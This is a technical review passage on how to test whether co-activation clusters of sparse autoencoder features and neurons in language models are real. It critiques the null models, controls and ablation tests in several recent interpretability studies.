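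Testing a community on new documents avoids the bias introduced by searching for it. Suppose a researcher finds a community of ten features on one set of documents and counts its joint firings on another 100,000 tokens. The ten features form 45 pairs with a total expected co-count of 4.5. If tokens are independent, a total of at least 15 has a probability of about 0.00007 by chance, even if no pair fires together on more than one token. Testing the group as a whole therefore detects associations that tests of individual pairs miss, and it requires one test per community instead of one for each of 134 million pairs.

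Stability can mean agreement between runs of the clustering algorithm, between halves of the documents, or between SAEs trained from different starting points. Agreement between runs of the algorithm is not evidence about the model. A common measure of agreement is adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical partitions and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Surrogates should go through the same comparison, because their clusters can be stable too. If tokens with many active features link most of the frequent features, both halves of the text will yield the same cluster of frequent features, and so will both halves of a surrogate that preserves the number of active features on each token.

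### Clusters by co-firing and clusters by direction

Li and colleagues tested whether features that fire together also have similar directions in the dictionary. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and recorded which features fired together within 256-token blocks, taking at most four blocks from each of 50,000 documents. They computed phi coefficients from these co-occurrences and applied spectral clustering, which uses eigenvectors of the similarity matrix to split the features into a preset number of clusters.

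With two clusters, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English cluster split roughly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. Four other measures of co-occurrence, including Jaccard similarity, also produced the code-and-mathematics cluster, but clusters based on phi matched the dictionary directions best.

They measured how well the co-firing clusters matched the features' directions in two ways. First they clustered the features again by the cosine similarity of their directions and calculated the adjusted mutual information between the two sets of clusters. Randomly permuting the direction-based labels gave a null distribution, and the real value was 954 standard deviations above it. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's co-firing cluster from its direction and tested it on a held-out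 fifth of the features. It did better than classifiers trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

The figure of 954 is large mostly because there are so many features. If two partitions each split 16,384 features into equal halves, their mutual information has a standard deviation of only about 0.00004 nats under permutation, so 954 standard deviations is about 0.04 nats. Mutual information reaches that value when 64% of features fall in matching halves, compared with 50% by chance. The real clusters may be unequal or more numerous, but such a result is compatible with a modest overlap.

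Permuting labels also treats every feature as independent evidence, but near-copies share both a direction and a firing pattern, so they will usually fall in the same cluster in both partitions. If the dictionary consisted of groups of eight copies, the same overlap would be about 119 standard deviations from chance instead of 954. That still leaves no real doubt that direction and co-firing are related. However, rejecting either null does not show that distinct clusters exist. If features varied smoothly from code to prose, both clusterings would split the continuum somewhere in the middle and agree about most features.

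| Null | What it preserves | What rejection shows |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted cluster labels (run) | The sizes of the clusters | Co-firing and direction are related |
| Random directions (run) | The co-firing clusters | The learned directions carry information about co-firing |
| Labels permuted among features with similar firing rates (not run) | Any link between cluster and firing rate | The relation goes beyond firing rate |
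| Each feature's documents shuffled within their source, then clustered again (not run) | How active each feature is in each source | The relation goes beyond the type of document |

Firing rate is a plausible confounder. The maximum possible phi is lower for two features with unequal firing rates, so clustering by phi tends to group features of similar frequency. Feature directions also vary with frequency. In a related SAE for the same layer, Li and colleagues sorted the features by firing rate and found that the last third aligned more closely with the leading principal components of the activations. A classifier could therefore beat random directions partly by identifying frequent features.

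The source of the documents matters even more, because the clusters line up with document types and a 256-token block nearly always comes from a single type. Surrogates that preserve only each feature's activity by source might well produce the same code-and-mathematics cluster. If the surrogate clusters matched the feature directions as closely as the real clusters do, the result would show only that features for similar kinds of text have similar directions. That would still be interesting, but it is a narrower claim than the existence of functional "lobes" like those of a brain.

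Li and colleagues also tested the dictionary vectors on their own, against the null hypothesis that they come from an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which has the same spread in every direction. For 16,384 random vectors with 2,304 coordinates, the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts that the 100 largest eigenvalues will be within about 12% of each other. The dictionary's eigenvalues fall off roughly as a power law, with an exponent of −0.47 in layer 12, so the largest is nearly nine times the hundredth. In layers 0 and 24, the exponents are about −0.25 and the ratio is about three.

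The isotropic null is therefore clearly false, but this is unsurprising, because an SAE learns directions that reconstruct activations, and activations are far from isotropic. The activations' eigenvalues fell off more slowly than the dictionary's, so the anisotropy of the activations may not explain the whole effect. A stricter test would be to train an SAE on Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations and compare its dictionary with the original.

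They did use a stricter null for clustering, a Gaussian with the same covariance as the dictionary. They measured clustering by how far the entropy of the real vectors, estimated from distances to near neighbours, falls below that of the Gaussian. A larger gap should mean more clustering, yet they report both a smaller gap and stronger clustering in the middle layers, so it is unclear which layers are the most clustered. Near-copies would also widen the gap, because they shorten the distances between neighbours.

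### Clusters that shrink as SAEs widen

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom compared SAEs of seven widths, from 768 to 49,152 features, on layer 8 of GPT-2-small. They counted how often each pair of features was active on the same token, with an activation threshold of 1.5, and compared the counts with those expected under independence. The real distribution was broader, with many pairs firing together less often than expected and some more often. As the SAEs widened, pairs that fired together more often than expected became less common. Clusters also became smaller and contained a smaller share of the features, though that share levelled off.

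They found clusters by linking features by Jaccard similarity and raising the cut-off until the largest connected group had at most 200 features. This rule produces clusters whether or not structure exists. In a shuffled version of the running example, a minimum of three shared tokens would join most features into one huge group, so the cut-off would rise to four, where nearly all the chance edges join isolated pairs. Real firing rates vary, so Jaccard similarities take many more values and the search can stop much closer to the point where a huge group forms. In a random graph just short of that point, a little over half of the features have at least one edge.

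The trend with width is hard to interpret for the same reason. A limit of 200 features is 26% of the smallest SAE and 0.4% of the largest. The number of active features per token levelled off at around 30 in the wider SAEs, so doubling the width roughly halves the average firing rate and quarters the expected co-count. The comparison with independence accounts for this, but the clusters have no such baseline. Running the same search on shuffled data at each width would show how much of the decline comes from the fixed limit and lower firing rates.

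Clarke and colleagues suggest that small SAEs have to combine general features, such as "red" and "circle", where a large one can have a single feature for red circles. Several of their clusters are convincing in a way that random groups would not be. One has a feature for each day of the week and an eighth that looks like a second Tuesday feature when studied alone. Seen alongside the others, it turns out to mark tokens with no space before the day's name. Plotting the cluster's activations by their principal components places the days in order around a ring.

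These cases came from a search for interpretable examples, so they show that meaningful clusters exist but not how common they are. Some clusters are incomplete. The cluster for months has no feature for May, although the SAE contains one, and a Gemma 2 cluster for number words runs from two to ten without "one". For Gemma 2, the search at first gave a very high cut-off because so many features fired together on the token that begins a text. Clarke and colleagues therefore had to exclude special tokens.

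### Keeping the top 1% of pairs

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used clusters to predict what a language model would learn from preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with one marked as better. They grouped about 65,000 SAE features from a version of Llama-3.1-8B because single features were too narrow for this task. They scored each pair of features by the mutual information between their on/off records, divided by the geometric mean of the two records' entropies. They then kept the top 1% of pairs, ran Leiden and dropped communities with fewer than four features, which left 814 clusters.

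Keeping a fixed share of pairs guarantees edges. With 65,000 features, keeping 1% gives about 21 million edges, or some 650 per feature, whether or not the dataset is shuffled. In the running example, the top 1% of a shuffled dataset would consist of the 617,000 pairs that share two or more tokens and about 725,000 of the 12 million tied pairs that share just one, picked arbitrarily. Leiden would divide this graph into communities too, so the number 814 is a product of the settings and not evidence of structure.

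Mutual information also has no sign. If two features are each active on half of the samples but never on the same one, their normalised mutual information is 1, the same as for two identical features. A cluster may therefore contain features that tend not to be active together. This is unlikely for rare features but possible when each sample is long enough for many features to be common.

The evidence for these clusters comes from using them to predict how training changes the model's responses. The changes predicted from the preference data closely matched the actual changes, with an R² of 0.9. In a second analysis, restricted to particular kinds of prompt, the R² was 0.58. But if the data predict the change in each feature, they will also predict the average change in many arbitrary groups of features. Repeating the analysis with random groups of the same sizes would show how much the clustering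 contributes.

### Neuron communities and causal tests

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) has the most extensive tests of what communities do. It links neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that influence the model's prediction on the same prompts, rather than neurons that are merely active on them. The paper estimates this influence by multiplying a neuron's activation at the last token by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction, then taking the absolute value.

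For each of ten million prompts, taken mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, they kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of 30 layers. They drew an edge between two neurons if the pair appeared together on at least five prompts and that count had a z-score of at least 8, given how often each neuron appeared. They ran the Leiden algorithm with the Constant Potts Model at six resolutions between 32 and 1,024, pooled the results and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They also set aside 17 neurons that were among the top five on more than 20% of prompts.

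The number of chance edges is easy to estimate if all neurons are equally likely to appear. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, for a total of 430,080 neurons and 9.2 × 10¹⁰ pairs. A neuron appears on a given prompt with probability 5/14,336, so the expected co-count is 10,000,000 × (5/14,336)² = 1.2. A z-score of 8 requires 11 shared prompts. Under a Poisson distribution, a pair reaches that count with probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁸, so about 6,600 pairs would pass by chance, or roughly one for every 65 neurons.

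Even those edges are unlikely to form communities. With z-scores as weights, the lowest resolution joins two neurons only if their z-score exceeds 32, which takes 37 shared prompts and has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ by chance. Weak associations are a serious worry at this scale, while sampling noise is not. Two neurons that each appear on 10% of prompts share 100,000 by chance, and an excess of about 2.5%, which a slight preference for the same kind of text could produce, gives a z-score of 8. A stricter edge threshold would not show whether the neurons do anything together.

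Shilov and colleagues addressed this by intervening on about ten million new prompts. They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. A community explains its layers' contribution on a prompt if three conditions hold for the same set of layers:

1. Setting the community's neurons to zero changes the prediction, with a divergence of at least 0.7.
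2. Setting all neurons in those layers to zero, apart from the always-on ones, also changes it by at least 0.7.
3. Setting all neurons in those layers to zero apart from the community and the always-on ones changes it by at most 0.2.

The last condition is the most demanding. The first condition alone would be weak evidence, because zeroing neurons can disrupt a model in uninteresting ways, as with the high-variance hubs. But general disruption cannot explain why a prediction survives when a few neurons replace thousands.

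At least one community met all the conditions on 10.3% of the new prompts. Requiring a single community to explain at least four layers lowered the figure to 8.7%, and requiring 12 lowered it to 3.3%. Communities of at most 16 neurons met the conditions on 6.7% of the prompts. The best single resolution reached only 5.7%, so the communities depend considerably on the resolution. Choosing the six resolutions on the original prompts alone gave the same six, with coverage of 10.2% on those prompts.

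One community promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". It has six neurons in six layers, and 99.7% of the prompts it explains end in "an". On 8,000 other prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Keeping only those six neurons and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053. Removing any one of the six made hardly any difference because the others could compensate, so tests on single neurons would have missed this group. By contrast, a community that copies names from earlier in the text failed almost completely without one particular neuron.

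Some communities could pass the tests on some prompts by chance, because thousands of them are each tested on many prompts and several sets of layers. In a separate run with one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues measured this random baseline by shuffling neurons between communities within each layer, which preserved the communities' sizes and layers. The real communities explained 9.9% of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.9%. Some of the 2.9% may come from shuffled groups that happened to contain one decisive neuron, like the one in the copying community. The gap shows that it matters which neurons are grouped together, though the shuffled groups still explained nearly a third as many prompts as the real ones.

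That baseline starts from finished communities, so it does not test the graph or the algorithm. A fuller test would shuffle each neuron's appearances among prompts that end in the same token, build a new graph, and run the same interventions on its communities. If these communities explained as many prompts as the real ones, knowing which neurons matter after each token would be enough to find equally effective groups, without information about which neurons occur together.

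## Deciding whether a real association belongs to the model

An association that passes every statistical test can still come from the dictionary or the text rather than the model's computation, so the dictionary and the text each need a separate control.

### What the dictionary adds

A feature fires when the activation vector points far enough along its encoder direction. If two encoder directions overlap, the same vector tends to push both features over their thresholds, whatever it represents. If the activations were Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction, the correlation between the inputs to the two thresholds would equal the cosine between the encoder directions. By the earlier table of latent correlations, two features with firing rates of 0.001 and a cosine of 0.5 would fire together on about 5.4 tokens in 100,000, compared with 0.1 if they were independent.

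Perpendicular directions are no guarantee of independence. For activations with covariance matrix Σ, the correlation is

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B).

If one direction has 100 times the variance of every other, and two perpendicular encoder directions each have a component of 0.1 along it, the correlation is again 0.50. A researcher can measure the whole effect by passing Gaussian noise with the mean and covariance of the real activations through the trained encoder. If a pair of features fires together as often on the noise as on the text, the encoder and those two statistics are enough to explain the co-activation.

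Training also affects which concept each feature tracks. In feature splitting, a wider SAE replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Suppose a feature fires on 100 tokens and shares six of them with another feature, which is strong evidence of an association. If the first feature splits into two that each fire on 50 tokens and share three with the other feature, both new pairs have p-values of about 0.00002. Neither pair would make the earlier list of 20,000 discoveries, although the model has not changed.

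Absorption can hide an association completely. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a feature for US cities that fails to fire on New York and Detroit, where a feature for the specific city fires instead. Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty because one feature is active instead of two. If a broad concept is present on 1,000 tokens and a narrow one on 100 of them, phi would be 0.31 with one clean feature for each. After complete absorption, the broad feature fires only on the other 900 tokens and phi is −0.003. Chance predicts just 0.9 shared tokens, so a co-count of zero is unremarkable and the two nested concepts look unrelated.

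Hedging is a different problem that arises when an SAE has too few features. Chanin and colleagues trained a toy SAE with a single feature on activations made from two concepts, each represented by a random direction in 50 dimensions. They varied how the second concept depended on the first.

| Chance of the second concept with the first / without it | What the single feature learns | Effect of a stronger sparsity penalty |
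|---|---|---|
| 20% / 20% | The first concept | None needed |
| 20% / 0% | The first concept plus about a quarter as much of the second | Does not help |
| 20% / 10% | The first concept plus some of the second | Removes the mixing |
| 10% / 20% | The first concept minus some of the second | Does not help |

The cause is the reconstruction error. In the second row, the first concept appears alone on 20% of inputs and with the second on 5%. Let the feature's direction lie at an angle θ from the first concept towards the second. Projecting an input onto that direction leaves a squared error of sin²θ if the first concept is alone and 1 − sin 2θ if both are present, so the average error is

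0.20 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ).

This is 0.050 for a pure feature and reaches its minimum of 0.038 at about 13 degrees. At that angle, the second concept's share of the direction is 0.24 times the first's, close to what the trained SAE learned.

Hedging can create co-activation between other features. If the features for A and C both contain some of a missing concept B, tokens with B push both towards firing, and A and C look more closely related than they are. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found similar mixing in SAEs that had enough features but too few active at once. Its toy data had five concepts, with an average of two present at a time. One concept was correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other. An SAE with two active features per input learned all five correctly. Another SAE started from the correct solution but was allowed only 1.8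 active features on average. During training, its features for the four uncorrelated concepts each picked up a component of the fifth. When the correlations were negative, the components were negative too. In both cases, the four features overlap in direction, which makes them more likely to fire together even though their concepts are unrelated.

Good reconstruction does not rule out mixed features. In a larger toy model with 11 of 50 concepts present on average, an SAE with five active features had a mean squared error of 2.73 even though its features were mixed. The correct dictionary, also limited to five active features, had a higher error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe that most SAEs in common use allow too few active features.

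Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They added 64 features to each SAE and continued training it alongside a copy without the additions. If an old feature had contained part of a concept that a new feature now represents, the old feature's direction should shift along the new feature's direction. They compared this shift with the shift along random directions. The excess was by far the largest in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536.

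Correlations between features can therefore be higher or lower than those between the underlying concepts. Widening an SAE worsens absorption but reduces hedging, so important pairs are worth checking at several widths and sparsity levels. For a handful of pairs, labelling the concepts by hand on a sample of tokens allows a direct comparison of feature and concept correlations.

### What the text already contains

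Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show how much structure word co-occurrence can produce without any language model. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.6 million Wikipedia passages, ignoring word order. They then trained a small autoencoder to compress each list x of on/off values into m numbers and recover it as

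x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each word corresponds to one column of W. With m = 200, the columns formed clusters of related words, such as verbs, names and sports terms. The clusters weakened at m = 800, but weight decay, a penalty on large weights, restored them. In a version with m = 1,000, the columns for the twelve months lay in order around a circle. The raw data gave the same circle, because January appears with February and December more often than with August.

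The autoencoder benefits from giving co-occurring words similar directions, because each then helps to reconstruct the other. For example, "December" adds to the evidence for "Christmas". In 81% of the passages that mention "Beatles", the autoencoder reconstructed the word better in context than on its own.

From the text alone, we should therefore expect roughly a ring of month features or a cluster of sports features. The ring of weekdays that Clarke and colleagues found could also come from the text. The autoencoder shows that co-occurrence is enough to produce such shapes, but it is much simpler than a language model, where they could have another cause.

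Some structure comes from the task rather than from correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to give the relative positions of pairs of US cities, with each pair appearing only once, so that no two cities were correlated in the data. A linear readout of the network's embeddings still predicted the map positions of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions that encode coordinates reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%. Prieto and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two sources by checking whether a shape matches co-activation patterns in the data.

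A matching control would extend this question to every pair of features:

1. On one set of documents, find the tokens or topics that trigger each feature.
2. On a second set, count how often the triggers of the two features occur together.
3. Count how often the features fire together on the second set, using the same unit of text.
4. Look for pairs whose co-activation differs from the co-occurrence of their triggers.

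Suppose "December" occurs in 40 of the 391 blocks in the running example, "Christmas" in 30, and both in 20. If the words occurred independently, they would appear together in about three blocks. Two features that each detect only one of these words would both be active in 20 blocks, more than six times as many, and word recognition alone would explain the excess.

For co-activation on single tokens, the earlier formula for topics can treat each distinct token as a stratum. If two features fire only on the word "bank", which occurs 1,000 times, and each fires on 100 of these occurrences, their expected co-count is 100 × 100 / 1,000 = 10 instead of 0.1. The shared word is enough to explain a co-count near 10. A co-count of 40 would mean that the features depend on context and respond to the same uses of "bank", and a co-count of zero would suggest that they separate its meanings.

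Abstract features may have no obvious trigger, and a very narrow definition of the trigger just reproduces the feature. A match also doesn't rule out that the model uses the association. For example, a model that has learned from text that "December" makes "Christmas" more likely may well use this in its predictions.

### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

An untrained network controls for both the text and the architecture. The researcher takes a network with the same architecture but random weights, trains an SAE on its activations for the same text, and repeats the co-activation analysis. Even with random weights, every occurrence of a word starts from the same vector, and attention mixes in information from nearby words. An association that is equally strong in this network does not depend on what the model learned.

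A random dictionary instead keeps the trained model and replaces the learned feature directions with random ones. This baseline can still contain a lot of co-activation. If the activations were Gaussian and all their variance were spread evenly over 25 directions, the inputs to two random features would typically have a correlation of about 0.2 in absolute value. In the running example, more than 100,000 pairs would then co-activate on four or more tokens, compared with about 460 if the features were independent.

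Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested partly random SAEs on standard benchmarks. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three variants. One fixes the decoder directions at random values, one fixes the encoder directions, and a "soft-frozen" one keeps each decoder direction within a cosine of 0.8 of its random starting point. These are the averages over three runs for one type of SAE:

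| SAE | Explained variance | Concept detection by a single feature | Targeted editing of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Random guessing would score 0.50 on concept detection. A language model also wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict where the feature fires. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs and that current metrics are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They also cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs found features even in randomly initialised transformers.

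The conclusion about metrics is fair, but "match" is too strong. The summary compares the trained SAE with the best variant on each measure, and no single variant does comparably well on all of them. Across models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for editing. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to that starting point.

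Korznikov and colleagues did not measure co-activation. Their results imply that readable features and successful edits are not enough to show that a cluster depends on a learned dictionary, but not that a random dictionary would produce the same cluster. Whether two features fire together depends on the encoder, which both frozen-decoder variants still train. The frozen encoder is therefore the right baseline for co-activation, with firing rates matched to those of the trained SAE.

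Their synthetic experiments give another reason for caution about rare features. The data had 3,200 independent concepts with very different frequencies. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them frequent. A few shared tokens are the most convincing evidence of association when features are rare, but rare features are also the least likely to correspond to a real concept.

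### Intervening on a group of features

An association could pass all these controls without the model using it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers ablate a group of features (set them to zero) or amplify them, and measure how the model's predictions change. Any large change to the activations can affect predictions, so they need to compare the effect with the effects of similar interventions on random groups of features.

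The random groups have to be active in the first place. In the running example, a random group of 20 features has an average of 0.02 active features per token, so ablating it changes nothing on about 98% of tokens. A fair comparison matches the random groups to the real one in several ways:

- **Size:** the same number of features in each layer.
- **Firing rate:** similar rates over the whole text, and similar activity on the prompts used in the test.
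- **Strength:** a similar length for the vector Σ z_j d_j that the ablation removes, where z_j is a feature's activation and d_j its decoder direction. Ten features with an activation of 5 remove a vector of length 16 if their directions are perpendicular, but of length 50 if they are identical.

If ablating a group of features had a larger effect than ablating any of 99 random groups of comparable features (p = 0.01), that would show that the group's features matter more than comparable ones, but not that they belong together. Shilov and colleagues tested the grouping itself by swapping members between groups. An ablation with no effect is weak evidence that the model does not use a group, because other features may compensate.

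### Modules from a handful of prompts

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used interventions to test groups found with very little text. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed three countries with their capitals and then asked for a fourth. At each token, they kept the five most active features per layer. They linked features in adjacent layers if their activations over the prompt correlated above 0.9, removed features active on more than 1% of tokens in general text, and treated each connected group as a module.

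With only about 30 tokens, a correlation of 0.9 means little. Two features that are active only on the same single token have a correlation of exactly 1, so every feature that fires only on "China" will be linked to the others in neighbouring layers. The evidence that the modules matter therefore has to come from the interventions.

Deng and colleagues ablated one module and amplified another, using a differently worded question. With the China module ablated and the Nigeria module amplified, the model answered "English" when asked for the main language in China. An intervention succeeded if the model gave the answer for the new concept, the new relation (such as currency instead of capital), or both:

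| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about ten countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation of 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changes to eight verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The controls did not include random groups matched on size, firing rate and strength. The success criterion makes up for much of this, because general damage to the model is very unlikely to make it name Nigeria's capital when asked about China's. For country facts, ablating the modules also left accuracy at 100% on other country questions and 93% on translation. The verb modules were less specific, and ablating them reduced accuracy on the other tasks to between 64% and 73%.

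The success rates are probably somewhat optimistic. Deng and colleagues selected the modules by hand, partly based on the effects of ablating them, and chose the amplification strength that gave the highest success rate. The strength mattered a lot, since doubling the best value for changing the country reduced success from 96% to 54%.

It is also unclear how much co-activation contributed. Using only the most influential feature for each concept and relation gave success rates of 83%, 83% and 75% on country facts. Whole modules did better, but they also changed the activations more. A more informative control would use the same number of features active on the word "Nigeria", chosen without regard to their correlations, and retune the strength. If those features worked equally well, knowing which features fire on the word would be enough.

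### Causal targets and co-activation in a single-cell model

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compares interventions with co-activation. Kendiukhov ablated 120 features of Geneformer, one at a time, while the model processed 200 cells, and recorded which features in later layers changed. A later feature counted as a causal target if the change was at least moderately large and went in the same direction in more than 70% of cells. Between 91% and 95% of causal targets also had an edge from the earlier layer in the co-activation graph, which Kendiukhov takes as validation of both methods.

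The overlap is what chance would produce. The co-activation graph has so many edges that nearly every feature is a target, so even a random set of features would overlap with it almost completely. Each layer has 4,608 features, which gives these figures:

| Layers | Causal targets | Share that are also co-activation targets | Share of all features that are co-activation targets |
|---|---|---|---|
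| 0 to 5 | 1,113 | 90.6% | 89.0% |
| 5 to 11 | 996 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 881 | 91.7% | 91.3% |

The largest difference, between layers 0 and 5, is about 18 features, or two standard deviations if the causal targets were drawn at random. Features that never fire cannot be targets of either kind, so leaving them out would further raise the overlap expected by chance.

The two graphs also have no source features in common, so no pair was tested both ways. A proper test would use the same sources for both and check whether each source's causal targets co-activate with it more than other features with similar firing rates do. It could also use the direction of the effects. Ablating the source reduced the target's activity in 80% of the causal links, which predicts positive co-activation, and increased it in the other 20%, which predicts avoidance.

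Causal links can also depend on the choice of SAE. With SAEs trained on a single cell line, 52.9% of the links joined features that shared a biological annotation. The share rose to 68.8% with SAEs trained on several tissues, using the same model and cells, and was 68.5% when Kendiukhov switched to cells from other tissues. The multi-tissue SAEs covered only four layers, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the choice of SAE affects this measure more than the choice of cells does.

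Intervening on a model also gives only weak evidence about the world the data came from. Kendiukhov used the links to predict how suppressing one gene would change the activity of another, and compared the predictions with laboratory experiments. The predicted direction was right in 56.4% of cases, against 50% for guessing, and the predicted and measured sizes had a correlation of only 0.038. He concludes that the model encodes which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others.
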